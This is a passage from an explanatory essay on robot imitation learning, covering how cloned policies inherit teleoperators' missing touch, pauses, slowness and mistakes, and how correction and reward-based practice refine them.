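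How much skill people lose by working through a rig depends on the task and the rig. The match videos suggest that losing fingertip touch alone can make a delicate job take four times as long, but the woman in them was still using her own fingers. The expert teleoperators in the π0.7 shirt-folding test failed about a fifth of the time at a job most adults rarely fail at by hand, partly because the robot arms were unfamiliar. The roboticist Benjie Holson, whom Brooks quotes, guesses from videos that teleoperated robots are precise to within about one to three centimeters, which he says is good enough for towels and T-shirts.

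### A push that stops on contact

Suppose a leader arm pushes back a little when the robot meets resistance. An operator uses it to press a plug into a socket, one millimeter at a time. After four pushes she feels the plug seat, so she stops and lets go. A camera can't distinguish a seated plug from one a few millimeters short, so the log contains five moments that look the same, four labeled "push" and one labeled "stop".

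A policy that sees only the current image can at best learn how often each action went with it. Writing $c$ for whether the plug has seated,

$$P(\text{push} \mid o) = \sum_{c} P(\text{push} \mid c)\,P(c \mid o) = 1 \times 0.8 + 0 \times 0.2 = 0.8$$

If the policy picks actions with these probabilities, it stops too early in 59 percent of attempts, keeps pushing on a seated plug in 33 percent, and stops at the right moment in only 8 percent. A policy trained to minimize the average squared difference between its movements and the operator's would instead move forward 0.8 millimeters at every step and never stop.

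The operator made no mistakes here, and the policy copies her as accurately as its input allows. A thousand more demonstrations would only estimate the 0.8 more precisely. DAgger wouldn't help much either, because the operator's new labels would depend on a sensation that the policy still couldn't detect.

A policy that plans several steps at once could learn to push four times and stop, but this would fail with a deeper socket. A better policy would store its last command and detect that the arm hadn't moved as far as commanded. *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026) addresses a similar problem, in which a fully informed teacher takes different actions in situations that look identical to its student. Its method gives the student a memory and a plan computed from the initial scene, though memory causes problems too.

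### Settling on the wrong cause

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, gave a name to what happens when a policy bases its actions on something that merely accompanied the demonstrator's. They illustrate it with a car whose camera sees both the road and the dashboard. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. The policy learns to brake when the light is on, which predicts the recordings very well. On the road the light stays off until the policy brakes, and the policy waits for the light. With the dashboard covered it would have had to learn from the pedestrian in front of the car. The 1992 autopilot's reversed thrust rule was an early case of the same thing.

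Extra information can make a cloned policy worse. de Haan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in a realistic driving game that compared two policies, identical except that one was also given the car's recent path. The policy given the path predicted held-out demonstrations better, but when it drove, it covered little more than half the distance the other did. It also needed more than twice as many interventions and had nearly twice as many collisions, though the collision counts varied a lot between runs.

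Their remedy is to train one network under many different guesses about which inputs matter, then find out which guess is right. An expert can label situations where the guesses lead to different actions, or the policies can be run to see which earns more reward. Both options need information that the original recordings don't contain.

Real robots make this mistake too. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a test in which a robot had to pull a book from a shelf, horizontally or vertically depending on whether another book lay on top. In the demonstrations, the horizontal pulls were mostly against a white background. When tested against white, the policy often pulled horizontally even with a book on top, bringing that book down, and it succeeded only 44 percent of the time. After the researchers identified the misleading demonstrations and rebalanced the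 data, it succeeded 84 percent of the time.

The camera had recorded the upper book, but the data lacked the demonstrator's reason for choosing a pull, which anyone who has used a bookshelf would infer without thinking. In a similar example from *CIVIL* (2025), a cup always stands next to a bowl during training. The person knows that only the cup matters for making coffee, but the robot may find the cup by looking for the bowl.

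### Copying oneself

A driver waits at a red light for 60 seconds, then drives for 40. If a computer logs ten decisions a second, it collects 1,000 decisions, and only one differs from the one before. A policy that always repeats the previous action would predict 99.9 percent of these decisions correctly, but if it controlled the car, it would stay at the light after it turned green.

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) call this the copycat problem in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*. They cloned experts on six simulated movement tasks, giving each clone the last two observations, which were enough to infer the previous action. They measured how well a separate network could predict the next action from the preceding nine. On all six tasks the clone was more predictable than its expert, and for the simulated humanoid the prediction error was nearly 40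 times smaller for the clone than for the expert. More predictable clones tended to perform worse. A two-legged walker fell because it kept its right knee extended when it should have bent it, and some clones of a running "cheetah" never started to move.

Wen and colleagues reduced the problem by training the network to discard information about the previous action, except where it helped predict the next one. Newer policies may have the opposite problem. *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (2025) reports that diffusion policies, which refine random numbers into actions, depend on their past actions much less than experts do. To correct this, its method trains them to predict past actions along with future ones. A policy with a memory therefore doesn't have to repeat itself, but it must learn how far its next movement should depend on the last, and low error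 on the recordings doesn't guarantee that it has.

A policy with memory can also draw false conclusions about the world from its own past actions. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, imagine two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on the expert's choices learns, correctly, that the box the expert opens contains the prize. When the model has to choose, it has no information about where the prize is, so it picks a box at random. It then treats its own choice as though the expert had made it, and predicts a prize with certainty.

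One can put numbers on how long such a delusion survives. Suppose the operators in the recordings reached for the correct box 95 percent of the time, and a camera tells a full box from an empty one 80 percent of the time. The policy reaches for the left box at random, and the box looks empty. If the policy counts its own reach as evidence, its probability that the prize is in the left box is

$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.2}{0.95 \times 0.2 + 0.05 \times 0.8} \approx 0.83$$

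Without that false evidence, the 0.95 and 0.05 both become 0.5, and the probability is 0.2. A robot acting on the first figure would keep searching the empty box.

Ortega and colleagues propose treating the model's own actions as interventions, which change what happens next but aren't evidence about facts missing from the model's input. They compare this to the copy of each movement command that the brain sends to its sensory system, which may be why people can't tickle themselves. Their solution requires knowing what causes what, which a list of recordings doesn't provide. The danger is smaller when the camera image shows which task the robot faces, as it often does.

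This problem differs from the plug policy's failure, which comes from missing information and can happen even in a policy with no memory. The delusion arises only when a policy treats its own past actions as evidence. Later work summarized by MATS, an AI safety research program, describes a related problem in which a model that has produced several actions also implicitly predicts what kind of agent produced them. If this applies to robots, a policy that fumbles once could start to act like the clumsier operators in its data.

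### Adding a sense, or taking one away

Zhang and Deng say that most groups still collect demonstrations without recording touch, because the sensors are expensive and wear out quickly. They describe OmniTacTune, a system that adds touch afterwards. It leaves a vision-based policy unchanged and adds a small network that uses touch readings to make slight corrections while the arm moves. On tasks that depend on contact, success rates rose from 5–40 percent to 85–100 percent after 40 to 80 minutes of training on the real robot.

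That is a very large gain, but the small network learned by reinforcement, so the robot got practice as well as touch. Practice with the camera alone might have produced some of the improvement.

*GABRIL* (2025) records where people look while they demonstrate and uses this during training to discourage a policy from relying on irrelevant parts of the image, so the robot doesn't necessarily need a new sensor. In the dashboard example, the driver would have been looking at the pedestrian. Gaze data recovers a little of the reason for an action, since people usually look at what they are about to respond to. But an expert may respond to something at the edge of vision without ever looking at it.

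In *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025) hid information from the demonstrator but left it in the recording. In one experiment, people teleoperated a robot to put pegs into holes of various shapes, watching through cameras on the robot. For some demonstrations, the researchers masked the hole in the operator's view, so the operator had to search for the fit. In two maze games, they showed the player only the immediate surroundings. In both the robot experiment and the games, policies cloned from the blindfolded demonstrators did better on new tasks than policies cloned from demonstrators who saw everything.

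An operator who sees a star-shaped hole goes straight in, and the recording shows how to insert a star. An operator who has to probe records a way of finding out, which also works for a hexagon. Zisselman and colleagues prove a bound in which one part of the clone's shortfall on new tasks grows with

$$\sqrt{I/m}$$

where $I$ is the amount of information about the particular task that the demonstrator uses, and $m$ is the number of tasks demonstrated. Halving what the demonstrator knows therefore does as much for this part of the bound as doubling the number of tasks. The blindfold has a cost when searching makes the demonstrations much worse.

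A good demonstrator for a cloned policy may therefore be someone whose situation resembles the policy's. The result also bears on disposition, because searching involves being ready to respond to whatever one finds. Learning from such a demonstrator requires a policy with memory, and the demonstrator must still be able to do the task. *BEAC* (2025) studies demonstrators in a similar position, such as someone using a robot to remove a rock buried out of sight. It finds that a policy has to learn when the person is searching and when they are doing the task, since the two require different actions in scenes that look alike.

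### Recording people's own hands

Hand-held grippers avoid part of the problem with rigs. A person holds a copy of the robot's gripper, usually with a camera attached, and does the task directly. The handle passes on the force of contact, so the gripper is much closer to the blind man's stick than a leader arm is. The robot later uses a similar gripper, although its arm may not reach every position the person's could.

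Wearable systems also record the movements of the body and fingers. Le Fil Robotique (2026) describes a humanoid policy called λ0 whose developers collected 500 hours of everyday activity from people wearing lightweight sensors and a camera. First-person video alone is cheaper still, but developers have to estimate the movements from the images. In both cases they must convert human movements into robot movements, and a five-fingered pinch may have no equivalent for a two-jawed gripper.

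Le Fil Robotique also reports on EgoHumanoid-V2, a successor to the system that combined video with robot recordings. Its developers claim scores comparable to those of teleoperation-trained policies on four real tasks, without any robot demonstrations of those tasks. The article calls for caution because the claim came without figures and nobody had yet reviewed the work.

Recording people's own hands captures a more ordinary and probably much better skill than recording them on the numb rig. But operators of the numb rig could not respond to touch, while people using their bare hands do so all the time. If touch isn't recorded, the cause of many of their actions is missing from the data, as it was for the push on the plug.

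A recording of positions without commands can lose much of a skill, even when the same hand replays it. In *Learning Prehensile Dexterity by Imitating and Emulating State-only Observations*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2024) recorded an expert, itself a trained policy, controlling a simulated five-fingered hand. They kept the positions of the hand and the object but left out the commands, as a perfect video would. A standard controller then moved the same hand through the same positions. It hammered in a nail in 28 percent of attempts, moved an object to a target in 34.5 percent, and opened a door in 10.5 percent.

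The hand went roughly where the expert's had gone but didn't press as the expert had. Training in the simulator, with a reward for making the object move as it had in the recordings, raised success to about 93, 96 and 76 percent. The resulting policy had no touch readings, but it was given the exact positions of the hand and the object, which no camera provides.

### Brooks's case against dexterity without touch

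Brooks published his essay in September 2025, when several companies had announced that they would train humanoids largely on video of people at work. His argument is roughly this:

1. Machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text partly because engineers prepared the data in ways that suited human hearing, vision and language.
2. They could do so because people had long since learned to capture, store and transmit these signals.
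3. Nobody has done this for touch.
4. Human dexterity depends on touch.
5. So training on data without touch won't produce human dexterity.

He also thinks the usual kind of policy, which maps what the robot senses now to what it does now, is the wrong thing to learn. People seem to follow a plan and adjust it by touch as they go. He concludes that profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity are more than ten years off.

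He quotes Holson's explanation that folding shirts needs only pinching, lifting and a view of the cloth, so robots that can do it don't refute him. Holson has also proposed fifteen harder tasks for humanoids that an eight-year-old could do. One is to hang up a men's dress shirt that starts with one sleeve inside out, with at least one button fastened.

Premise 3 looks weaker. Some touch sensors use a small camera to film the back of a soft gel as it deforms against an object. Zhang and Deng note that developers can treat the result as one more camera view and process it with a network built for images. This kind of touch data is easy to store, and decades of work on images apply to it. But the sensors are bulky, and at 30 to 60 frames a second they miss the fast vibrations that signal a slip, so they record only part of what skin senses.

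Premise 4 is true of people, but a robot might manage with other information. In Han and colleagues' simulator, a robot hand learned through practice to hammer without touch, but only with exact information about where everything was. OmniTacTune supports Brooks's view that touch is valuable, but its large gains on particular tasks after about an hour of training make his timetable look pessimistic. Success on particular tasks still falls short of general dexterity, however, and Brooks complains that impressive robot hands rarely generalize beyond the one task shown in the video.

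Brooks praises a device from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that attaches a robot hand to a glove, about ten centimeters from the wearer's own hand. The wearer's fingers move the robot's fingers and feel some force at the joints, while sensors on the robot hand record touch. He therefore objects to particular data, not to learning from demonstrations as such. His objection seems largely right for training on video alone in jobs that depend on contact.

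### What a missing body might mean

To find out why a sense matters, researchers would have to vary the operator's access to it and the policy's access separately, keeping the task and the number of demonstrations the same. If touch helped the policy only when the operator had it too, the benefit would come from better demonstrations or from showing the policy what the operator was responding to. If touch helped a policy cloned from an operator who couldn't feel, it would have to be helping in some other way, perhaps by making it easier to recognize situations the operator had judged by eye.

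Such an experiment treats the body as a source of information, which engineers can add one sensor at a time. Dreyfus also thought that having similar bodies leads people to find the same things similar and the same outcomes satisfying. A pressure sensor may detect that a robot is gripping someone's arm hard, but not that this hurts. The policy could still learn to loosen the robot's grip if the operators had loosened it at the same readings.

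If a policy had every signal its operator had and still failed where the operator succeeded, that failure would be more relevant to Dreyfus's argument. But the cause might still be too few demonstrations or too small a network, and comparing sensors couldn't rule those out.

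## Experiments on what the copy reproduces

People who teleoperate robots differ in skill, speed and preferred ways of doing things. If policies cloned from different operators differ in the same ways, they probably got those traits from the operators. Researchers can also edit a trait out of the recordings and see whether it disappears from the cloned policy. All the policies in these experiments are trained only by cloning, with no later correction or practice.

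### Skilled and unskilled operators

Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, had six people teleoperate a simulated arm. Two were experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced, and each recorded 50 demonstrations per task. In one task the arm moved a soda can from one bin to another, and in a harder one it fitted a square nut over a rod. The researchers then trained two networks to copy each pair's demonstrations, one using only the current observation and the other also using a memory of earlier ones.

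| Operators cloned (100 demonstrations) | Can, no memory | Can, memory | Nut, no memory | Nut, memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced pair | 57% | 92% | 22% | 39% |
| Adequate pair | 72% | 95% | 27% | 45% |
| Experienced pair | 83% | 99% | 59% | 66% |

These figures are averages over three training runs. The researchers tested each policy on 50 attempts at regular intervals during training and kept its best score, which probably inflates every policy's result a little.

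Better operators produced better clones in every column, but the size of the difference depended heavily on the network. On the can task, the difference almost disappeared when the network had memory. The inexperienced operators took longer and presumably hesitated more, and a policy without memory may not have reliably distinguished the stages of a hesitant demonstration.

Adding the inexperienced pair's nut demonstrations to the experienced pair's raised the success rate of the policy with memory from 66 to 73 percent, but lowered the other policy's from 59 to 47 percent. The policy with memory seems to have learned something useful from the extra recordings, perhaps because they covered more positions of the arm and the nut. If cloning passed on only movements, the clumsier demonstrations should have made both policies clumsier.

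Another test shows more clearly that cloning also copies failures. For each starting position of the can, the recordings contained one successful and one failed attempt. A policy that reproduced both in proportion would succeed about half the time. The network without memory succeeded 64 percent of the time and the one with memory 70 percent, though picking the best score may account for some of the excess over half. Both networks did much better when they learned only from the two experienced operators.

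### A pause that became permanent

Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, taught a low-cost arm to put a green felt ball in a basket and ignore two red ones. The operator who recorded the demonstrations usually waited before moving, for a median of 2.8 seconds. A diffusion policy trained on these recordings failed to start in 106 of 110 attempts. Cowling then cut the wait from the recordings and trained another diffusion policy, which failed to start in only 15 of 150 attempts.

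The frozen policy did something its operator never did, because the operator always moved in the end. At 30 frames a second, a 2.8-second wait is 84 frames. The policy executed 24 actions at a time, and in 61 of those 84 frames the next 24 recorded actions were all "stay still". A perfect imitator that couldn't tell these frames apart would therefore stay still in about 73 percent of its decisions, each lasting 0.8 seconds. The chance that it would still be waiting after 12 decisions, or roughly ten seconds, is

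$$0.73^{12} \approx 0.02$$

The real policy usually waited the full 30 seconds until the attempt ended. The reasons it exaggerated the pause aren't entirely clear, but dim light during testing contributed. Five of the policies started in 16 of 50 attempts under brighter light and in only 2 of 50 under dim light.

SmolVLA, a compact vision-language-action model, froze in 94 of 200 attempts after training on the same recordings. ACT, a policy trained from scratch that predicts 100 actions at a time, never froze. Cowling suggests that ACT's predictions were long enough that most included the operator's first movement, whereas the other two policies often predicted only stillness. But a version of the much larger model π0.5 predicted only 50 actions at a time and never froze either, so prediction length can't be the whole explanation.

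The operator presumably had a reason to pause, such as making sure the recording had started. The policies had no access to that reason, and how the pause affected their behavior depended on the network.

### Which parts of the timing belong to the task

*VOLT* (2026) says that experts often demonstrate tasks slowly and cautiously to avoid mistakes, because better demonstrations tend to produce better policies. The equipment also slows them down. *DemoSpeedup* (Guo, Xue and colleagues, 2025) reports that even people with more than 100 hours of experience couldn't teleoperate as fluently as they used their own hands. The paper attributes this to the restricted view, the missing sense of touch and delays in the equipment.

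Cloned policies reproduce this slow pace. To find out how much of the slowness the task required, Guo and colleagues cloned the recordings as usual, then had the clone propose many actions for each recorded moment. They assumed that the operators had needed precision where the proposals agreed, and that the exact movement mattered little where the proposals varied widely. They sped up the recordings more where the proposals varied than where they agreed, and trained a new policy on the result.

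On a real two-armed robot, with 100 demonstrations per task, a sped-up version of ACT put a pen in a cup in 24 of 30 trials, taking about 8 seconds. The original ACT succeeded in 16 of 30, taking about 19 seconds. The faster version also cut the time to sort yogurt bottles from 57 seconds to 20, with about the same success rate. Much of the operators' slowness was evidently unnecessary for these tasks.

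A conveyor-belt task tested whether the policy could adjust its pace. The robot had to pick up a scanner, grab a moving bag, scan it and put it in a basket. A diffusion policy trained at the belt's original speed succeeded in 28 of 30 trials at that speed, but in only 7 of 30 when the researchers doubled it. Its successful trials took 13.4 seconds on the normal belt and 13.0 on the fast one, so it hardly sped up from the pace it had learned from the operators. A person doing this job would notice bags getting past and hurry.

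The policy trained on sped-up recordings did much better on the fast belt, succeeding in 27 of 30 trials. It did so with a faster routine that happened to suit that belt, since it too took about the same time on both belts (6.2 and 6.0 seconds).

Li, Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Faster Imitation by Re-timing Demonstrations Within the Controller Limit*, argue that operators move slowly throughout a task, not just during the delicate parts. In the simulated tasks from Mandlekar and colleagues' study, operators used only a third to two thirds of the movement the controller allowed per step. Their speed far from the object was between 0.88 and 1.33 times their speed near it. If they moved slowly near the object only because the task required it, one would expect them to move much faster away from it.

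Li and colleagues instead merged consecutive commands whenever the robot could carry out the combined movement in one step. In 200 test runs per task, this raised the success rate for moving the can from 92 to 96 percent and shortened successful runs from 110 steps to 92. On a difficult task, assembling a frame and hanging a tool on it, the success rate rose from 16 to 24 percent and runs shortened by more than a third. Doubling the speed everywhere reduced success on that task to zero.

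They tried speeding up the variable stretches, as Guo and colleagues recommend, but this worked badly on the can task. In most of those stretches, the operator was already moving the can about as fast as the controller allowed. This is in slight tension with the claim that operators were uniformly slow, although that claim is about averages. Both groups could be right about their own setups, since they tested different robots on different tasks.

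The method helped clones of less skilled operators more. On the can task, the success rate of policies cloned from six operators of mixed skill rose from 55 to 80 percent when merging could combine up to four commands, while the rate for policies cloned from one proficient operator rose from 92 to 96 percent. Some of what a clone inherits from a clumsy operator may therefore be wasted time, which an engineer can remove without finding a better operator.

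Some slowness is necessary for the task. *SAIL* (Arachchige, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that runs a cloned policy faster than its demonstrations but slows down for grasping and other precise movements. Without those slowdowns, success on the more precise simulated tasks fell by up to 31 percentage points. At high speed, the simulated robot sometimes threw the can out of the workspace. The hardware also requires some delays. In Li and colleagues' nut task, merging commands while the gripper was closing lowered one policy's success rate by 26 points, because the gripper needed time to close.

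Comparing demonstrations might separate these sources. *AdaTempo* (2026) uses the relative tempo that different demonstrations share as its signal for speeding up. If everyone slows down just before inserting a plug, the task is probably the cause, whereas a pause that only one person makes halfway across the table probably comes from that person. But the operators usually share a rig too, and they may all slow down near the socket because the camera has a poor view of it.

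### Trying again

Li and colleagues also tested how well cloned policies recover. They sped up one random stretch of 16 steps in an otherwise normal run, measured how far the arm strayed from its usual path, and recorded whether the run still succeeded. They did this about 1,000 times for each task and type of policy. The success rate stayed near normal until the arm had strayed 40 to 90 millimeters, depending on the task. Beyond that, it dropped to between 15 and 40 percent and didn't fall further at larger distances.

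If errors always compounded, success would have kept falling with distance. Instead it leveled off, which suggests that a policy in an unfamiliar situation had a modest but fairly steady chance of recovering. That is a disposition to recover, though a much weaker one than a person would have after being nudged a few inches.

Robots also try again after missing an object. In Cowling's study, 23 of ACT's 150 successes came after the gripper had first closed without the ball. A policy can do this even if its demonstrations contain no retries. After a miss, the ball is still on the table and the gripper is near it, which looks much like the approach in any demonstration, so the policy approaches again. This explanation doesn't work when recovery requires a different kind of action. Zhao and colleagues' policy usually failed with face-down shirts, which it would have had to turn over.

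Two diffusion policies trained on the same 100 demonstrations differed in how often they recovered from a missed grasp. One missed its first grasp in 8 of 10 attempts but got the ball between its jaws in 5 of those 8. The other missed its first grasp in 19 of 20 attempts and recovered once. The policies differed only in the randomness of training, so the operator can't explain the difference. As with the toy car's two steering rules, the same recordings allowed very different recoveries. With only two policies, it's hard to know how common such differences are.

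Starting from an unfamiliar position causes similar trouble. *SkillWeave* (Tamura, Dong and colleagues, 2026) divided long tasks into parts, such as reaching for a nut, unscrewing it and putting it in a container, and cloned a separate policy for each. A policy that works by itself can fail when the previous one leaves the hand slightly away from where its own demonstrations began. The system therefore generates several possible movements from the earlier policy and picks the one that ends closest to those starting positions. Success over whole tasks still averaged only 27 percent. This method keeps the next policy in familiar situations but doesn't make it any better at coping with unfamiliar ones.

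Researchers could directly test whether a policy copies operators' ability to recover from mistakes by training two policies on the same task. The two sets of recordings would be equally large, but only one would include deliberate slips and retries. The researchers could then disturb the robot in ways that neither set contained. If the policy trained on slips and retries did better, it would have learned something more general than the retries it was shown.

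### Keeping different methods apart

Operators also choose different ways of doing the same thing. Suppose half of them take a sleeve at the cuff, at position $-1$, and half at the shoulder, at $+1$. A policy that outputs one position $a$ and minimizes the average squared error,

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(a+1)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(a-1)^2 = a^2 + 1$$

will choose $a = 0$, the middle of the sleeve, where nobody took hold of it.

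A diffusion policy avoids this by learning to remove noise. During training, the computer adds random noise $\epsilon$ of size $\sigma$ to a recorded action and asks the network to predict the noise, given the observation $o$:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\left\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(a+\sigma\epsilon,\ \sigma,\ o)\right\|^2\right]$$

Predicting the noise amounts to estimating the original action. In the sleeve example, the best estimate is $\tanh(x/\sigma^2)$, where $x$ is the noisy position of the grip. For $x = 0.3$, a little toward the shoulder, this is 0.29 when $\sigma$ is 1, 0.83 when $\sigma$ is 0.5, and almost exactly 1 when $\sigma$ is 0.2. To act, the policy starts with pure noise and moves toward its estimate in several passes while the noise level falls, so a small random offset toward the shoulder grows into a firm choice of the shoulder.

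The policy must also keep to its choice. If it chose again at every instant, it might set off for the cuff and then turn back toward the shoulder. Zhang and Deng explain that action chunking reduces this danger because the policy commits to a short sequence of actions, typically half a second to two seconds long. But the next chunk may follow a different plan. Arachchige and colleagues saw successive predictions diverge in this way and make the robot jerk, especially at high speed.

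One remedy averages the overlapping parts of successive chunks, but averaging a plan to grip the cuff with a plan to grip the shoulder could bring back the useless grip in the middle. Another generates several candidate chunks and keeps the one that best fits what the robot has just done. With either remedy, the policy still can't change its plan mid-chunk, even if someone bumps the arm.

Mandlekar and colleagues' results suggest that a memory of earlier steps also helps policies learn from operators who use different methods. On the nut task, adding memory raised success by about 5 points for policies cloned from one proficient operator and by about 25 for those cloned from all six operators. Memory may help a policy finish the task with the method it started with. The larger gain could also have come from learning better from the less skilled operators' recordings, because the six operators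 differed in skill as well as method.

A policy that keeps two methods separate preserves the operators' movements, but it may not learn why they chose one method over the other. For example, an operator may grab a shirt by the shoulder because the cuff is tucked under the collar. If the camera shows the tucked cuff and enough recordings include it, the policy can learn to make the same choice. Otherwise the choice depends on the random starting noise, and the policy will sometimes reach for a cuff it can't grasp.

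### More demonstrations

Cowling trained the four kinds of policy on 12, 25, 50, 100 and 200 of the ball demonstrations. Each smaller set was part of every larger one. The successes, over ten fixed arrangements of the balls, were:

| Policy | 12 | 25 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 1/40 | 11/40 | 18/40 | 37/40 | 35/40 |
| π0.5 | 16/40 | 28/40 | 27/40 | 30/40 | 29/40 |
| SmolVLA | 2/40 | 4/40 | 21/40 | 14/40 | 15/40 |
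| Diffusion policy, initial wait removed | 0/20 | 6/20 | 25/50 | 6/30 | 12/30 |

More demonstrations changed how ACT failed. With 12, it usually closed the gripper in the wrong place; with 25 or 50, it often reached the ball but lost it; and with 100, it rarely did either. Each column is a separate set of policies trained from scratch, so no robot learned from its earlier misses, even though the progression looks a bit like a beginner improving.

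The π0.5 results make it harder to say whose skill a clone inherits. With 12 demonstrations, π0.5 got the ball between its jaws in 27 of 40 attempts, while ACT did so in 6 of 60. Both learned the task from the same operator. Most of π0.5's advantage presumably came from recordings of other robots, on which its developers had already trained it. The operator showed it which ball to pick up and where to put it, but may have contributed little to its ability to reach.

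The training method also affected how much of the operators' skill the policy reproduced. π0.5 succeeded in 4 of 110 attempts when Cowling adjusted only a tiny fraction of its parameters, compared with 130 of 200 for the version in the table.

Cowling kept the amount of training the same for every set, so training on 200 demonstrations repeated each recorded moment about 17 times less often than training on 12. Any leveling off may therefore reflect too little training, and it doesn't show that π0.5 had learned all it could from 25 demonstrations. Variety probably matters more than quantity. Cowling cites a 2025 study by Lin and colleagues, which found that more environments and objects improved generalization more than additional demonstrations of each one.

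### What success rates cannot show

Success rates from a few trials are imprecise. Cowling retested twelve policies on the same ten arrangements, and their scores changed by two successes out of ten on average. He estimates that two policies must differ by about six successes out of ten before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Arachchige and colleagues tried their system ten times on each of seven real tasks, and it did not beat the simpler sped-up policy by that much on any of them. The combined results are stronger evidence for their system, which succeeded in 48 of 70 trials, compared with 34 for the simpler policy.

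The person scoring the trials can also make mistakes or favor one policy. Cowling's operator knew which policy was running, and a check against the recordings corrected 27 of 1,340 results. Toyota Research Institute's 2025 evaluation of large multitask policies guarded against favoritism by hiding from testers which policy they were scoring. Larger and blinded tests make a success rate more trustworthy without changing what it measures.

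Policies with similar success rates can have different abilities. After training on 200 demonstrations, SmolVLA succeeded in 15 of 40 attempts and the diffusion policy in 12 of 30. But SmolVLA failed to start in 19 of its attempts and succeeded in 15 of the other 21, while the diffusion policy almost always started and then often missed the ball. Trimming the recordings might fix SmolVLA, but the diffusion policy's recordings had already been trimmed.

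Even a perfect score does little to show whether a policy has copied the operator's disposition or only the movements. All ten of Cowling's arrangements lay within the area his demonstrations had covered. ACT's 37 successes out of 40 show that it could adjust its reach to different ball positions in that area, which replaying recorded movements couldn't do, but not how it would respond if the ball rolled away or someone moved the basket while the arm was on its way. To compare ACT with its operator, testers would have to make the same changes while the operator was at the controls.

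## Robot trials that add correction and practice

Cloning is often only the first stage of training. Developers can then have a real robot attempt the task using the cloned policy. An operator may watch and take over when the robot is about to fail, which adds more of the operator's skill to the training data. The robot may also keep trying by itself and learn from which attempts succeed, and these attempts can include actions that no operator ever performed.

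### Taking over from the robot

The original form of DAgger requires people to label actions that they aren't performing, which is difficult. Suppose a policy lets a car drift to the right while a person at a disconnected wheel supplies the labels. The person turns a little to the left, but the car keeps drifting, so they turn further. The computer records a sharp left turn, although a slight one would have been enough if the wheel had been connected.

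In 2019 Michael Kelly and colleagues introduced HG-DAgger, or human-gated DAgger, to avoid relying on labels from people who aren't controlling the car. The person watches the policy drive, takes control when the car seems to be getting into trouble, and hands it back afterwards. Only what the person does while in control becomes training data, so every label comes from someone who can feel the car respond. In simulated and real driving, the method did better than DAgger and plain cloning.

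Recordings of takeovers also have gaps. If a robot closes its gripper beside a sleeve and the operator takes over two seconds later, the recording shows how to get out of a bad grip but not how to avoid it. In RaC, a 2025 method from Zheyuan Hu and colleagues, the operator first steers the robot back to a familiar position and then demonstrates the step again.

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$*, used takeovers to train a vision-language-action model of that name at Physical Intelligence. They acknowledge that taking over disrupts the task, that even expert operators correct inconsistently, and that operators can't do much about subtler faults such as slowness. The training nevertheless treats every action in a takeover as good, which is reasonable only if experts always correct well, so takeovers can also pass on an operator's bad habits.

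Takeovers are more directly relevant to disposition than ordinary demonstrations are, because they show how a skilled person responds to situations that the policy's own actions created. But everything the policy learns from them still comes from the operator.

### How reward selects among actions

Potter points out that training needs either examples of a task done correctly or enough knowledge of correct performance to score an attempt. Reinforcement learning uses scores. For $\pi^{*}_{0.6}$, people label each attempt a success or a failure. Each step subtracts one point and a failure subtracts many more, so the fastest successful attempt gets the best score.

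A single score for a long attempt doesn't identify which movements helped. A separate network therefore learns to estimate how many steps remain before success. That estimate with a minus sign is the value, $V(o)$. The advantage of what the robot did over the next $N$ steps, if the attempt hasn't ended, is

$$A = -N + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t)$$

Suppose a half-folded shirt is estimated to need 60 more seconds. The robot spends 5 seconds pulling the hem flat, and the estimate falls to 45. The advantage is $-5 - 45 + 60 = 10$, because the movement saved 10 seconds. If the robot drops the hem instead and the estimate rises to 70, the advantage is $-15$.

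The value resembles one part of maximal grip, the tennis player's sense of getting closer to the right position or further away, but $\pi^{*}_{0.6}$ uses the value only in training.

The policy learns to predict the actions in all the attempts, good and bad, much as in cloning. The difference is that each action comes with a note stating whether its advantage exceeded a threshold. When the robot works, its developers set the note to "positive", so the policy favors actions like those that went well. In simplified form,

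$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid o) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid o)\, P(\text{good} \mid a, o)$$

Suppose the old policy grips a sleeve at the shoulder 70 percent of the time and at the cuff 30 percent. Shoulder grips turn out well 20 percent of the time, and cuff grips 80 percent. Multiplying how often each grip is used by how often it turns out well gives 0.14 for the shoulder and 0.24 for the cuff, so the new policy chooses the cuff about 63 percent of the time.

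An action that the old policy never takes has a product of zero, however good it would have been. Networks generalize, so this limit isn't absolute, but a robot practicing this way can't easily discover that a face-down shirt needs turning over if it never tries. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that their robots explore little and rely on randomness and takeovers for new solutions.

### Espresso, laundry and boxes

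The espresso test required a pair of robot arms to grind and tamp the coffee, lock the filter into a commercial machine, extract a double shot and serve it within 200 seconds and without a spill. The other tests were folding laundry and assembling cardboard boxes. In each test, Amin and colleagues compared the final policy with one trained on human demonstrations of the task. The comparison policy wasn't quite a pure clone, because its earlier general training had used value estimates.

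For espresso and a varied set of laundry, practice and takeovers together more than doubled the number of successes per hour and cut failures roughly in half. The success rate exceeded 90 percent on everything except the varied laundry. For boxes, successes per hour fell after the first round, then rose to twice the starting rate after the second. Each round included 600 unaided attempts and 360 with takeovers.

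In two experiments, the robot practiced without anyone taking over or recording new demonstrations, and people only judged whether each attempt succeeded. In one, which used T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of 300 attempts raised successes per hour by 50 percent. In the other, the comparison policy often folded an orange T-shirt with the collar facing down. Amin and colleagues began to count only collar-up folds as successes, and after two rounds of 600 attempts the robot succeeded 97 percent of the time.

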